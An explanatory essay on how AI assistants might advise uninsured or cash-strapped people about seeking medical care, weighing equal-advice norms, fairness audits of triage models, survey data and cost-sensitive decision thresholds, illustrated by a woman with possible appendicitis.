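# How AI assistants should advise people to seek medical care when they cannot afford it

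## The decision, and who faces it without money for care

Many people now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot whether they should see a doctor about a symptom. Some add that they cannot afford to, especially in the United States, where patients often pay a large part of the bill. There is no agreed rule for how an assistant should take this into account.

A 34-year-old woman cleans houses for a living and has no health insurance. Her stomach began to ache around the navel last night, and the ache is slightly worse this morning. She has no fever and managed to eat some toast. She describes this to an AI assistant, mentions that she still owes money for her last emergency visit, and asks whether she has to go in. Most stomach aches like hers pass without treatment, but a few are the start of appendicitis, which needs hospital care and can lead to a ruptured appendix within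 a few days. The assistant cannot press on her abdomen or test her blood. If it sends her to an emergency department and she has indigestion, she will owe money for an examination she did not need. If it tells her to rest at home and she has appendicitis, she may reach the hospital later, much sicker, and with a larger bill.

### Triage and its two errors

Triage means judging how urgently a person needs care, and what kind. Four urgency levels cover most of what an adviser can tell someone: go to emergency care now, see a clinician within 24 to 48 hours, see one within weeks, or look after yourself at home. Advice to move to a higher level, such as from home treatment to a clinic, is called care escalation.

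Researchers who test triage often use a similar scale. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that in a 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, three physicians independently sorted written patient cases into non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent and emergency.

An adviser can recommend care that is too urgent or not urgent enough. The second error is under-referral, which many papers call under-triage. The same test, which Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) published as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, included cases of diabetic ketoacidosis. In this complication of diabetes, a lack of insulin turns the blood acidic, which can kill without prompt treatment. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reported that ChatGPT Health directed such patients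 to an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours when they needed to go to an emergency department.

Over-referral, or over-triage, is advising more urgent care than the person needs, such as sending someone with a two-day-old cold and no trouble breathing to an emergency department.

In both definitions, whether someone "needs" care depends on when the need is judged. Physicians who set the correct answer for a test case usually work from the facts available when the question is asked, because nobody has the final diagnosis then. By that standard, a stomach ache that might be appendicitis can warrant an examination today even if it turns out to be indigestion, though the person who paid for the examination may later decide it was unnecessary.

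### Nurse lines, symptom checkers and assistants

Nurse lines offered triage advice without a clinic visit long before chatbots existed. A nurse line is a telephone service, usually run by an insurer, a health system or a government, on which a nurse asks about the caller's symptoms and recommends a level of care. The nurse normally follows a written protocol for the main complaint, which starts with questions about the most dangerous possibilities. The first "yes" sets the urgency level, but the nurse can depart from the protocol, for example by sending in a caller who sounds worse than the answers suggest. Nurse lines also make errors in both directions, recommending too much care or too little, but the caller talks to a trained person and the service has a record of which protocol the nurse used.

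A symptom checker is a website or app that does a similar job without a nurse. The user enters their age, sex and main symptom, then answers further questions, most of them multiple-choice. The software applies fixed rules or a statistical model to the answers and returns a list of possible causes, an urgency level, or both. Its designers choose the questions in advance and usually give users no way to say they can't pay, so the result doesn't take their finances into account.

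A general AI assistant differs from both. The user can write anything, in any order, and leave out anything, and no clinician takes part. A language model composes each reply from all the preceding text, so no fixed protocol determines which questions come up or which answer leads to which level. A remark about insurance can therefore change the reply, whether or not the developer intended it to.

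Experts disagree about how much the open format helps. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that the ChatGPT Health test forced a choice between lettered answers and suppressed clarifying questions, which is not how consumers use these products. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health AI team, similarly said in Axios' *The era of Doctor AI is already here* that real conversations run over several turns and that the model asks for more context. But Bob Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Axios that a doctor who hears "I have a headache" asks to hear more, and that the tools "don't naturally do that". If the assistant asked the woman with the stomach ache whether the pain has moved to her lower right side, it would learn more than it has from anything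 she has volunteered.

### Who asks, and why

The most complete figures on people who turn to AI because of cost are in West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026). They come from the West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America, a joint venture of a non-profit health policy group and the polling company. Gallup surveyed 5,660 US adults from its standing panel, online or by mail, between October 27 and December 22, 2025, with a margin of error of 2.1 percentage points for the whole sample. Most of the percentages describe recent users, defined as people who had asked AI a health question in the 30 days before they answered.

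| Answer | Share | Base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have used AI for health information or advice | 25% | All adults |
| Used it because they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit | 27% | Recent users |
| Used it because they were unable to pay for a doctor's visit | 14% | Recent users |
| Were unable to pay, household income under $24,000 | 32% | Recent users in that income group |
| Were unable to pay, household income $180,000 or more | 2% | Recent users in that income group |
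| Did not see a provider they otherwise would have seen, because of AI advice | 14% | Recent users |

Respondents could choose more than one reason, so the 27% and the 14% overlap and cannot be added together. Cost was far from the most common reason. Of recent users, 71% wanted answers quickly and 59% liked to do their own research before seeing a doctor. Other barriers ranked near cost: 42% wanted help outside business hours, 21% had no time to make an appointment and 16% could not get access to a provider. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) similarly reports that seven in ten health conversations in ChatGPT take place when clinics are normally closed and the emergency department may be the only place open.

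The published figures do not all seem to be based on the same group of people. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Gallup's own account of the survey, project that about 14 million adults skipped a visit. But if recent users are 25% of adults, they number about 66 million, and 14% of that is only about 9 million. The projection works if recent users make up nearly 40% of adults. Another comparison also gives about 40%: 58% of recent users asked about physical symptoms, and West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about* puts the share of all adults who did so at 23%. Perhaps the larger group includes people who read AI summaries at the top of a web search and did not think of that as using a chatbot. If recent users are about 40% of adults, those who turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit make up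 between 5% and 6% of all US adults.

Gallup asked 2,407 people whether, in the past 30 days, anything AI told them had kept them from visiting a provider they "otherwise would have seen" (the wording appears in West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*). The answers don't show whether people needed the visits they skipped. Some avoided an unnecessary trip, and some may have stayed home with something serious. The 14% who skipped a visit are also not the same people as the 14% who could not pay.

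The question also misses people like the woman with the stomach ache. If she was never going to see a doctor because she could not afford one, AI advice did not keep her from a visit she would "otherwise" have made, and she would truthfully answer no. West Health reports that 84% of recent users "still saw" a provider. If that figure is the share who answered no, as it appears to be, it includes everyone who would not have gone anyway. As Wachter put it to Axios, without the AI tool, "what would you have done?" An insured user might have made a doctor's appointment, while an uninsured one might have searched the web or done nothing.

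KFF, a health policy research organisation, asked about cost in a different way and found a similar pattern. It polled 1,343 adults from February 24 to March 2, 2026, and 32% had used AI for physical or mental health information in the past year. Among those users, 19% said being unable to afford a provider was a "major reason", rising to 32% of those with household incomes below $40,000 (KFF, 2026). A further 27% of all users called cost a minor reason, as TechTarget's *KFF* reported from the same data. Cost was a major reason for 29% of users under 30, compared with 12% of those aged 50 and over. These estimates are rough because only 458 people in the sample had used AI for health. The margin of error is 6 points for all users and wider for any income group.

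In the same poll, about one adult in six (16%) had used AI in the past year for help with the woman's question of whether to see a doctor or seek care. *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) describes Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70 hours a week. She regularly asks ChatGPT or Copilot whether she needs to take time off for an appointment or can just keep an eye on the problem. She faces the same decision as the woman, though her constraint is time.

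KFF's *Poll* (2026) also found that 42% of people who asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a doctor. *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*, by the policy group Texas 2036, notes that KFF did not ask them why, so the figure does not separate people who got better, people who felt reassured and people who could not afford the next step. Texas 2036 also reports that 40% of uninsured adults had used AI for health, compared with 31% of insured adults. Mental health explains much of that gap. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to ask AI about their mental health (30% against 14%), while KFF found no difference by insurance in questions about physical health.

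KFF (2026) polled 2,480 adults again in May 2026 and found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. The share was about three in ten at every income level. This time KFF asked about cost only in connection with social media. Among people who use social media for health advice, a quarter of those with incomes below $40,000 said a major reason was that they lacked a regular provider or couldn't afford to see one, compared with 6% of those with incomes of $90,000 or more. The link between low income and seeking free advice is therefore not limited to AI, and some of these people would presumably look elsewhere if assistants declined to answer.

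People short of money are still a minority of those who ask. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), based on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, found that 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, against 28% of lower-income adults. Low cost was a reason for 22% of all adults, or 43% of the 1,919 chatbot users in the sample (Pew Research Center, 2026). This measure is looser than KFF's because it can include people who like free information but could still pay a doctor. Developers who tailor an assistant's advice to its average user will therefore be advising someone who can probably afford to follow it.

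The number of people who cannot afford care may be growing. Gallup classes people as "cost secure" if they can get good care and pay for visits and prescriptions. CBS News' *Less than half of Americans can afford quality healthcare, Gallup finds* reports that their share of the population fell from 61% in 2022 to 49% in 2025. The decline extends well beyond the uninsured, who made up 12% of adults in KFF's March poll (2026).

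### Four answers to the same question

There are four main positions on what the assistant should tell the woman with the stomach ache.

1. The same symptoms should get the same advice, so if her pain warrants an examination today, she should hear that in the same terms as a person with full insurance.
2. The cost to the user should count in the decision, so the assistant should require a higher probability of serious illness before sending her in than it would for someone whose insurer pays.
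3. The assistant should keep the urgency level and change the route to care, meaning where and how she gets care of that urgency and who pays for it, for instance by directing her to a clinic that charges according to income.
4. Assistants should not stand in for care that people cannot reach, because a chatbot that makes do for patients without money leaves them with a lower standard of medicine and eases the pressure to give them a better one.

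## First position: the same symptoms should get the same advice

One argument for giving the woman with the stomach ache the same advice as an insured person is that her unpaid hospital bill does not change her chance of having appendicitis. An adviser who calls the pain less urgent because of the bill is telling her something false about her health.

Softer advice for people who mention money would also mean a lower standard of care for poorer people, even if nobody intended it. Bernheim, Ross and colleagues (2008), in *Influence of Patients’ Socioeconomic Status on Clinical Management Decisions*, interviewed 18 primary care physicians in Connecticut. Many said that a patient's means should not affect the standard of care, yet all of them described changing care because of it, for example by postponing tests or avoiding referrals to specialists. One suspected that a patient had sleep apnea,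 a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The patient could not afford a sleep study, so the physician put him on oxygen, while admitting that this was not the right treatment. The physicians generally believed they were acting in their patients' interest, but Bernheim and colleagues warn that such changes may still contribute to the gap in quality of care between richer and poorer patients.

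A user who mentions cost may also be hoping to hear that they can wait. In *Is the Standard of Care Always Worth the Cost?*, Goold (2013) recalls an uninsured patient with chest pain who did not want an emergency room bill. She cites this as a case where a doctor should try to persuade the patient that care is worth the money. An assistant that relaxed its advice when a user mentioned a bill would do the opposite. Some users who mention cost only want help finding somewhere cheaper, though, and it is hard to know how many are hoping to hear that they can wait.

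Advisers are often wrong, too, about what a person can pay. *Recommending Unfunded Innovative Cancer Therapies* (Bashkin, Dopelt and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 127 cancer doctors in Israel, where the public system covers many treatments but not all of the newest ones. While 86% agreed that patients should hear about every option whatever their finances, 59% said they often faced a dilemma over whether to suggest an unfunded treatment to someone short of money. One doctor said in an interview that he or she gives everyone the same information, because patients who seem to have nothing sometimes turn out to have help, while some wealthy patients refuse to pay. An assistant knows even less about a person's finances, since "I can't afford it" could mean that the woman has no money at all or that she would have to put off repairing her car.

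### How fairness audits build the norm in

Researchers who test medical AI for bias usually treat this position as the correct answer. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, gave language models written cases of children in an emergency department. Each model rated the cases on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale that many US hospitals use, on which 1 is the most urgent level and 5 the least. The researchers then added a single line to the same case, such as "Insurance Status: Uninsured; no coverage for medical services", and had the model rate it again. They left the symptoms, vital signs and examination findings alone, and calculated:

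change in ESI = level with the added line − level without it

A positive result means the model now rates the child as less urgent, which the researchers count as a shift towards under-triage. They count a negative result as a shift towards over-triage.

The team also wrote the norm into the prompt, instructing the model to use only clinical facts and expected resource needs. The prompt lists "invalid determinants" that must not affect the level, including insurance, neighborhood income, housing and access to primary care. The only exception is context that "directly changes clinical urgency explicitly stated in the vignette". Even with this instruction, the most stable model, which the team had trained for the task, changed its rating after about 5% of the added lines.

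A model could pass such a test by ignoring everything in the added line. To rule this out, Aljohani and colleagues also added findings that ought to raise the urgency, such as an active seizure, and checked that the ratings changed. But the main measure compares a model's answer only with its own earlier answer. A model that gives a child with meningitis the same low urgency rating, whether or not the child is insured, shows no bias by this measure, even though the rating is wrong.

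Other audits apply the same rule in both directions, so favouring poorer patients also counts as an error. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises an audit by Omar and colleagues, who presented each of 1,000 emergency cases in 32 social and demographic versions. They found, among other differences, that models sent homeless patients to urgent care more often. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) call the rule "counterfactual invariance", meaning that changing a non-clinical detail alone should not change the decision. They told a version of GPT-5 that two patients had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit, then asked it which one should get a scarce service. The model tended to choose hourly workers over executives. They acknowledge that some ethical theories would defend giving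 priority to the worst off, but they object to a model doing this without disclosing it.

The norm is easiest to defend for diagnosis, since few people would argue that a doctor should find a different disease because the patient is uninsured. In *Do poor patients suffer from inaccurate diagnoses more than well-to-do patients?*, 45 hospital residents diagnosed written cases that differed only in whether the patient seemed rich, seemed poor or had no stated background. Their accuracy did not differ significantly across the three versions. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports how far three Chinese language models changed their diagnoses when researchers altered details such as income or insurance. Advice about what to do next is more open to dispute, because the patient has to carry it out and pay for it.

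### Whether a clinician may recommend second best

Doctors faced this problem long before chatbots. Goold discusses a fictional patient, Mrs. Howard, who comes to an emergency room with severe abdominal pain. She knows she has gallstones, and the resident is almost certain that her gallbladder is inflamed. She asks to skip the $200 ultrasound because she would have to pay for it herself. The senior doctor refuses, arguing that the cost of a test should play no part in diagnosis when there is a standard of care to follow.

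Goold is less sure. She accepts that treating like cases alike is fair, but points out that Mrs. Howard differs from the usual patient because her history and symptoms already point to a diagnosis. If the scan would add little information, her wish to save the money is a reason to consider skipping it. The doctor should try to persuade her to pay if it would add a lot. Goold says she could not decide which applies without talking to Mrs. Howard and examining her.

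Professional codes support parts of both positions. The American Medical Association's *Opinions on Financing & Delivery of Health Care* (2016) tells physicians to base recommendations on medical need and to ensure access to needed care regardless of a patient's means. But it also tells them to choose the course that uses fewer resources when the likely benefits and harms are similar, and to disclose when limited resources affect a decision. The later wording from the American Medical Association (2022) keeps both conditions. The passage is about "shared societal resources", not the patient's own savings, and neither version settles the harder case in which the cheaper option is worse and the patient is paying.

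*Professional obligations when patients pay out of pocket* (2009) addresses that case, drawing on the ethics literature and interviews with seven primary care physicians in North Carolina who treat lower-income patients. It defends recommending a less effective treatment if the patient would otherwise go without any. A doctor might prescribe a generic blood pressure drug when a much more expensive one works only moderately better, or order an X-ray instead of a CT scan. Patients can also reasonably choose a worse option when the consequences are not dire, as with some decisions about pain control. The article adds that a doctor can defend even substandard care in a malpractice case if a reasonably well-informed patient rejected the first recommendation. That defence works only if the doctor told the patient about the better option.

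Bioethicists disagree about whether a doctor should go along with such a choice. *Cost-equivalence and Pluralism in Publicly-funded Health-care Systems* (Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2017) argues for allowing it because people value outcomes differently, the evidence is often uncertain, and patients have a right to make decisions about their own lives and take responsibility for them. The paper also sets out the objections that knowingly giving worse treatment breaches the duty to do good for the patient, predictably causes harm and may waste public money.

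This argument applies better to a patient who does not want the best treatment than to one who wants it but cannot pay. If the woman with the stomach ache would see a doctor for free, she is staying home because of money, and her choice is weak evidence of her values. Bernheim and colleagues draw the same distinction, noting that a cheaper and less effective drug may be appropriate for a patient but does not necessarily reflect what that patient believes or wants.

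The review *An Update on Post‐Surgical Wound Healing Management and Lower‐Cost Alternatives* proposes a compromise in which clinicians discuss what the patient can afford "without creating a lower safety standard". They should explain how good the evidence for the cheaper option is, still offer the conventional treatment when it is clinically necessary, and agree with the patient on when to seek more help.

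In nearly all of these examples, a clinician has already assessed the patient and has some idea of what the patient would lose with the cheaper option. Nobody has examined the woman with the stomach ache, and she needs an examination to find out whether resting at home is safe. The case for second-best treatment therefore gives only limited support to second-best triage.

### Where identical advice falls short

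Suppose an assistant tells two people with the same pain to see a doctor today. The insured person goes, but the uninsured person stays home because of the bill and has no further guidance. The same advice has helped only one of them. A physician in the Connecticut interviews saw the same problem in diabetes care, and said that being too rigid meant some patients would not come back.

Some researchers classify this kind of advice as a medical error. Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver (2010) use the term "contextual error" for a plan of care that is inappropriate because the clinician overlooked the patient's circumstances, including their finances and access to care. They sent actors posing as patients to practices in Chicago and Milwaukee. The actors made 399 unannounced visits to 111 internists, following scripts with hints about the patient's medical condition and circumstances (Moyer, 2010).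 The physicians followed up the hints about circumstances less often than the medical ones. An assistant that ignored every remark about insurance would do well in the audit by Aljohani and colleagues but badly in this one. The two tests are compatible, because the Aljohani audit measures the urgency rating and this one measures the plan, but advice to a person at home usually contains both.

Some measures of fairness do not require identical answers. Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage in Primary Care*, argue that equity requires a fair opportunity to reach a good outcome, which may take more than equal treatment. One measure they recommend compares the share of people needing urgent care whom the system identifies in each group. In their invented example, the system catches 180 of 200 such patients in the best-off group (90%) but only 55 of 80 in the worst-off group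 (69%). They would investigate any gap above five percentage points. To close the gap, a developer might have to treat groups differently, for instance by asking more questions of people who describe their symptoms in unusual terms. But this measure also assesses only the advice, so it counts an uninsured person as a success once the system has told her to seek urgent care, even if she stays home.

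Another difficulty is that researchers and professional bodies wrote the norm for settings where patients compete for care. Hospital staff use the ESI to decide which of the patients who have already arrived should be seen first. In the United States, the hospital must screen them whether or not they can pay. If insurance affected the rating, an uninsured child could wait behind a healthier insured one, which would be unfair. The American Medical Association's rule against considering "perceived obstacles to treatment" likewise comes from its guidance on allocating scarce resources such as intensive care beds. The woman at home is deciding whether to go at all. She is not competing with anyone for a place, and she will bear most of the consequences of a wrong decision either way, so the reasons for keeping insurance out of a hospital queue do not automatically apply to her.

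Lack of money can also be medically relevant. Someone with diabetes who says they cannot afford a doctor may have been rationing their insulin, which makes vomiting or confusion much more alarming. The exception in the prompt by Aljohani and colleagues would cover this if the case mentioned the rationing. In a real conversation the user may not mention it, and an assistant that has learned to disregard money may not ask.

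### What a defender can reply

A defender can agree that identical advice is more useful to some people than to others and still hold that the assistant should not call the symptom less urgent. If the woman cannot follow the advice, the assistant should help her follow it. The American Medical Association similarly asks physicians to help patients obtain care through public or charitable programs when patients cannot do so themselves. This reply keeps the urgency level unchanged but gives up the idea that everyone should receive the same answer word for word, which brings the defender close to the third position.

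The defender can argue that the difference between home and hospital calls for more caution at home. A nurse who rates a patient's urgency too low may notice the mistake while the patient is still in the waiting room. The Connecticut physicians who postponed a test could often check on the patient at the next visit. If an assistant wrongly reassures someone at home, probably nobody will be there to notice.

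The strongest reply is that the woman should weigh the cost herself. She already knows about her debt and will take it into account whatever the assistant says. If the assistant also quietly lowers the urgency of its advice because of the debt, the cost is counted twice, and she decides believing the danger is smaller than it is. With an accurate answer, she can still choose to stay home, but she knows the risk she is taking.

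This reply is least convincing for someone who will not seek care under any circumstances, because an accurate warning alone leaves her frightened and no safer. The defender can answer that an assistant cannot reliably tell her apart from someone who would go if the advice were firm enough. Whether firm advice leads more people to seek care than it deters is an empirical question, and Bernheim and colleagues found that physicians had no evidence base to guide them when they adapted care to what a patient could afford.

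## Second position: the cost to the user should count in the decision

People who want the bill to count can accept that it doesn't change the woman's chance of having appendicitis, because their argument is about how much she loses if she goes in and has only indigestion. An insured person would lose an afternoon and perhaps a small co-payment, but this woman would add a second hospital bill to the one she is still paying off. Because an unneeded visit would hurt her more, they think the assistant should require a higher probability of serious illness before it tells her to go in.

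### From two losses to a threshold

Any advice about whether to seek care combines an estimate of how likely an emergency is with a judgment about how bad it would be to miss one or to make an unneeded visit. Two clinicians can agree that a patient has a 10% chance of appendicitis and still give different advice, because one of them considers a missed case worse than the other does. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to AI. An assistant that keeps a sick person at home may have failed to recognise the danger, or it may have recognised it but given too much weight to avoiding unneeded visits.

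Suppose for now that the only choices are emergency care and staying home. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, start by giving a cost to each of the four possible results: going in with or without an emergency, and staying home with or without one. The costs can be medical, monetary or psychological. Comparing the right choice with the wrong one in each case leaves two numbers:

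- C_FN, the loss from a missed emergency (a false negative), is how much worse off someone with appendicitis is at home than she would have been in hospital.
- C_FP, the loss from an unneeded referral (a false positive), is how much worse off someone with indigestion is for having gone in.

If p is the probability of an emergency, then on average:

expected loss from staying home = p × C_FN

expected loss from going in = (1 − p) × C_FP

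Going in is the better choice when staying home has the larger expected loss, that is, when p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP. Solving for p gives the rule:

refer if p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, which depends only on the cost ratio, C_FN / C_FP. To set it, someone has to judge how many times worse a ruptured appendix is than an unneeded visit, without having to put a price on the ruptured appendix.

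Two physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, published the rule in 1975 for decisions about treatment. Their later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added the option of testing first, which requires two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the higher one. The same reasoning covers referral. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a paper on rural Burkina Faso, lists sending a patient to a higher level of care among the decisions that need a threshold.

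### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unneeded visit for a well-insured person. The threshold is then 1/11, or about 9%. If a bill makes the unneeded visit twice as bad for an uninsured person, and a missed emergency is just as bad as before, the ratio falls to 5 to 1 and the threshold rises to 1/6, or about 17%.

If 1,000 people each have a 12% risk of an emergency, we would expect 120 to have one and 880 not to. One unit of loss in the table equals one unneeded visit by an insured person.

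| Group of 1,000 | Loss if all go in | Loss if all stay home | Advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insured | 880 × 1 = 880 | 120 × 10 = 1,200 | Go in |
| Uninsured | 880 × 2 = 1,760 | 120 × 10 = 1,200 | Stay home |

The advice reverses for the uninsured group, although their symptoms and risk are the same. If they follow it, 880 people avoid an unnecessary bill, and 120 stay home with an emergency.

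The bill changes the advice only for people whose risk lies between the two thresholds. Someone with a 40% risk should go in with or without insurance, and someone with a 2% risk can stay home. The gap between the thresholds depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than an unneeded visit. If it is 100 times as bad, doubling the loss from the visit raises the threshold only from about 1% to about 2%.

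*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) allows for this kind of adjustment. It notes that the original model did not explicitly include the decision-maker's own values, and adds a factor for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment against the harms of the disease. The threshold is proportional to that factor, so doubling it would raise a 9% threshold to 18%. The worked example's figure is slightly lower, at 17%, because it assumes that people with a real emergency will pay for a hospital stay sooner or later, whatever the assistant tells them. The paper's formula instead counts the harms of treatment for everyone who receives it, including those who need it.

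### Why count the bill at all

Supporters can point out that any advice about whether to seek care depends on how much worse a missed emergency is considered to be than an unneeded visit. An assistant that advises a visit whenever the risk of an emergency is above 9% treats a missed emergency as ten times as bad, even if no one at the company chose that number. Yamin and colleagues found that this ratio varied considerably between models, and they describe an unstated default as an implicit value judgment.

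Doctors also differ in how readily they refer patients. Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues (2018), in *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, asked Dutch general practitioners how many unneeded referrals they would accept for each patient who had acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. Of the 313 who completed the survey, 26% said 10 to 25, 21% said 5 to 10, and 19% said 25 to 50. If a doctor applied those ratios to a borderline patient, the threshold for referral could be anywhere from about a 17% chance of having the syndrome down to 2%. The conversion is rough, because the question was about all referrals and most patients a doctor refers are at higher risk than the borderline one, but two of these doctors could still easily give the same patient opposite advice.

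Nixon and colleagues suggest that doctors sometimes mix the probability of a disease with the danger of missing it, without noticing. In an earlier survey, 553 practitioners overestimated the probability of disease in written cases. One explanation is that they were reporting how ready they were to act, which already takes that danger into account. If so, their answers imply cost ratios of about 16 for pneumonia, 17 for breast cancer and 21 for coronary artery disease. Nixon and colleagues consider these ratios realistic but have not tested the explanation in a clinic.

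Keeping the risk separate from the cost helps to answer the complaint that counting the debt misleads the woman about her risk. The assistant can tell her that her risk is 12%, that it would send an insured person in at that level, and that the bill is the reason it isn't sending her. She then has a true picture of her health and knows that the assistant has already counted the cost, so she is less likely to count it again.

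Supporters also say that a large bill is a harm and should be weighed like any other. Doctors routinely accept a small medical risk to spare a patient pain or a long recovery, and a debt that leaves someone unable to pay her rent may do more damage than either. Ignoring the bill is hard to defend when the user has just said that she cannot pay it.

Finally, people can inspect and criticise a written threshold. The Connecticut physicians who changed their care for poorer patients did so case by case, and a patient would have had trouble finding out how much her finances had affected her care. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes AI as an opportunity to make explicit such values that would otherwise stay unspoken or be left to medical professionals alone.

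### A set of weights from Nigeria

Few developers have published the weights they use. Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026), in *IyawoBench v2.0*, are an exception. They work for Iyawo Health, a company whose software helps staff at primary health centres in Oyo State, Nigeria, decide which patients to refer. Their benchmark has 200 invented cases of fever, based on statistics from 1,200 real visits. For each case a language model must choose between treating the patient at the centre, referring them the same day and referring them immediately. Gabriel and Olawuyi give every possible mistake a cost:

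| What the patient needs | Advice: treat here | Advice: refer today | Advice: refer now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment here | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Referral today | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Referral now | 20 | 8 | 0 |

A model's score is its average penalty per case, so lower is better. This table is for the "balanced" setting. In a second version, for places with plenty of room in hospitals, the penalty for treating an emergency at the centre is 50. In a third, for places where hospitals are nearly full, the penalty for immediately sending someone who could have stayed is 8 instead of 3.

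With three choices there are two thresholds, as in Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 paper. For a patient who either needs immediate referral or can safely stay, the weights in the table favour treating at the centre if the chance of an emergency is below about 8%, referring today between 8% and 20%, and referring immediately above 20%. The people in the worked example, with their 12% risk, would see someone today. If a bill doubled the weights for both kinds of unneeded referral, the thresholds would rise to about 14% and 33%, and the same people would stay at home. A middle option therefore makes the choice less stark, but the bill can still change the decision.

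The weights are more useful than the rankings that Gabriel and Olawuyi derive from them. They report an average cost of 1.86 for the best model in the balanced setting. But referring all 200 patients immediately would have an average cost of only 1.20 by the printed table, so the table and the reported scores do not match. They also call the weights illustrative and say a health system would need to calibrate them before use.

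Neither Gabriel and Olawuyi nor Yamin and colleagues propose a higher threshold for poorer people. Both papers argue that whoever deploys a model should state its weights. Gabriel and Olawuyi justify the weight of 3 by the burden that immediate referrals place on large hospitals, and their explanation of the table does not mention what the patient pays. Someone can agree that the weights should be explicit and still want them to be the same for everyone. A developer who raises the threshold for an uninsured user also has to accept that the weights should depend on how much money that user has.

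### Whose weights

The user has the best claim to set the ratio, since she will pay the bill and suffer the ruptured appendix if the advice is wrong. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* warns of a return to paternalism as "computer knows best", where software recommends whatever maximises life expectancy to a patient who would rather have less pain. A fixed ratio could override a user's priorities in the same way, whether it favours caution or saving money.

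Nixon and colleagues offer a way to ask her without requiring a number. They turn the formula round, so that it starts from the probability and gives the cost ratio at which the two choices are equally good:

break-even cost ratio = (1 − p) / p

Their example is a healthy woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, who has a 6% chance of developing a symptomatic infection. The break-even ratio is about 16, so antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat her would be at least 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. They suggest making this comparison separately for illness, public health and money, starting with whichever matters most. They judge that none of the three justifies antibiotics here, so the doctor should wait and see. For the woman with a stomach ache and a 12% risk of appendicitis, the ratio is about 7, so an assistant could ask her whether having appendicitis at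 home would be more than seven times as bad for her as paying for an unnecessary visit.

If nobody asks the user, the company decides by default. A company may face a lawsuit over a missed emergency but will never pay for an unneeded visit, so it has a reason to tell too many people to seek care. But that incentive does not always decide the outcome. Yamin and colleagues place the tested version of ChatGPT Health near the opposite extreme, with a strong tendency to avoid unneeded referrals.

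A hospital with a crowded emergency department benefits when people stay home, and so does an insurer that would have to pay for the visit. Either could present a high threshold for advising care as concern for the patient's finances. Yamin and colleagues say that there is "no universally correct utility function", and that a crowded urban hospital and an anxious parent at midnight may reasonably want different trade-offs. They recommend that a system without stated priorities either ask for them or apply a clearly stated default that favours safety. For hospitals, they suggest that local clinicians choose a target ratio and use it to set the threshold on cases they have reviewed, but a general assistant has no such group of clinicians.

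More data will not settle who should choose. Harskamp and colleagues conclude that science cannot determine how many unneeded referrals are acceptable for each missed case, and call for a discussion that includes people outside medicine. Nixon and colleagues acknowledge that doctors and patients sometimes disagree about the costs, but do not resolve the disagreement.

### Can users weigh the risk?

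Letting the user set the ratio assumes that she has a fairly stable view of how much risk she will accept. Chen, Cooper and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring Patient Tolerance for Future Adverse Events*, asked emergency patients with lower-risk chest pain how high the risk of a bad outcome would have to be for them to prefer admission to going home, and analysed 234 answers. The average threshold was 1 in 233 among patients shown the risk as a percentage and 1 in 2,425 among those shown it as a frequency (a number of people out of a larger group). Answers also shifted towards the first figure offered, and 59% of patients chose the lowest or highest value available. Chen and colleagues concluded that this way of measuring risk tolerance "does not seem to work".

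If wording alone can shift the threshold tenfold, an assistant could push a user towards staying home or going to hospital by how it phrases the question. A tenfold shift is much larger than the one from 9% to 17% in the worked example.

Patients can grasp a price more easily than a medical risk or benefit. In *Patient preferences for diagnostic testing in the emergency department*, Porath, Meka and colleagues (2018) gave 900 emergency patients in Michigan imaginary cases and randomly varied the price, risk and benefit of a test. For chest pain, 81% wanted the test when it was free and 59% when it cost $100. Making the test ten times as likely to find a treatable disease raised the share who wanted it only from 65% to 74%. A tenfold increase in the risk that radiation from the test would cause cancer made almost no difference.

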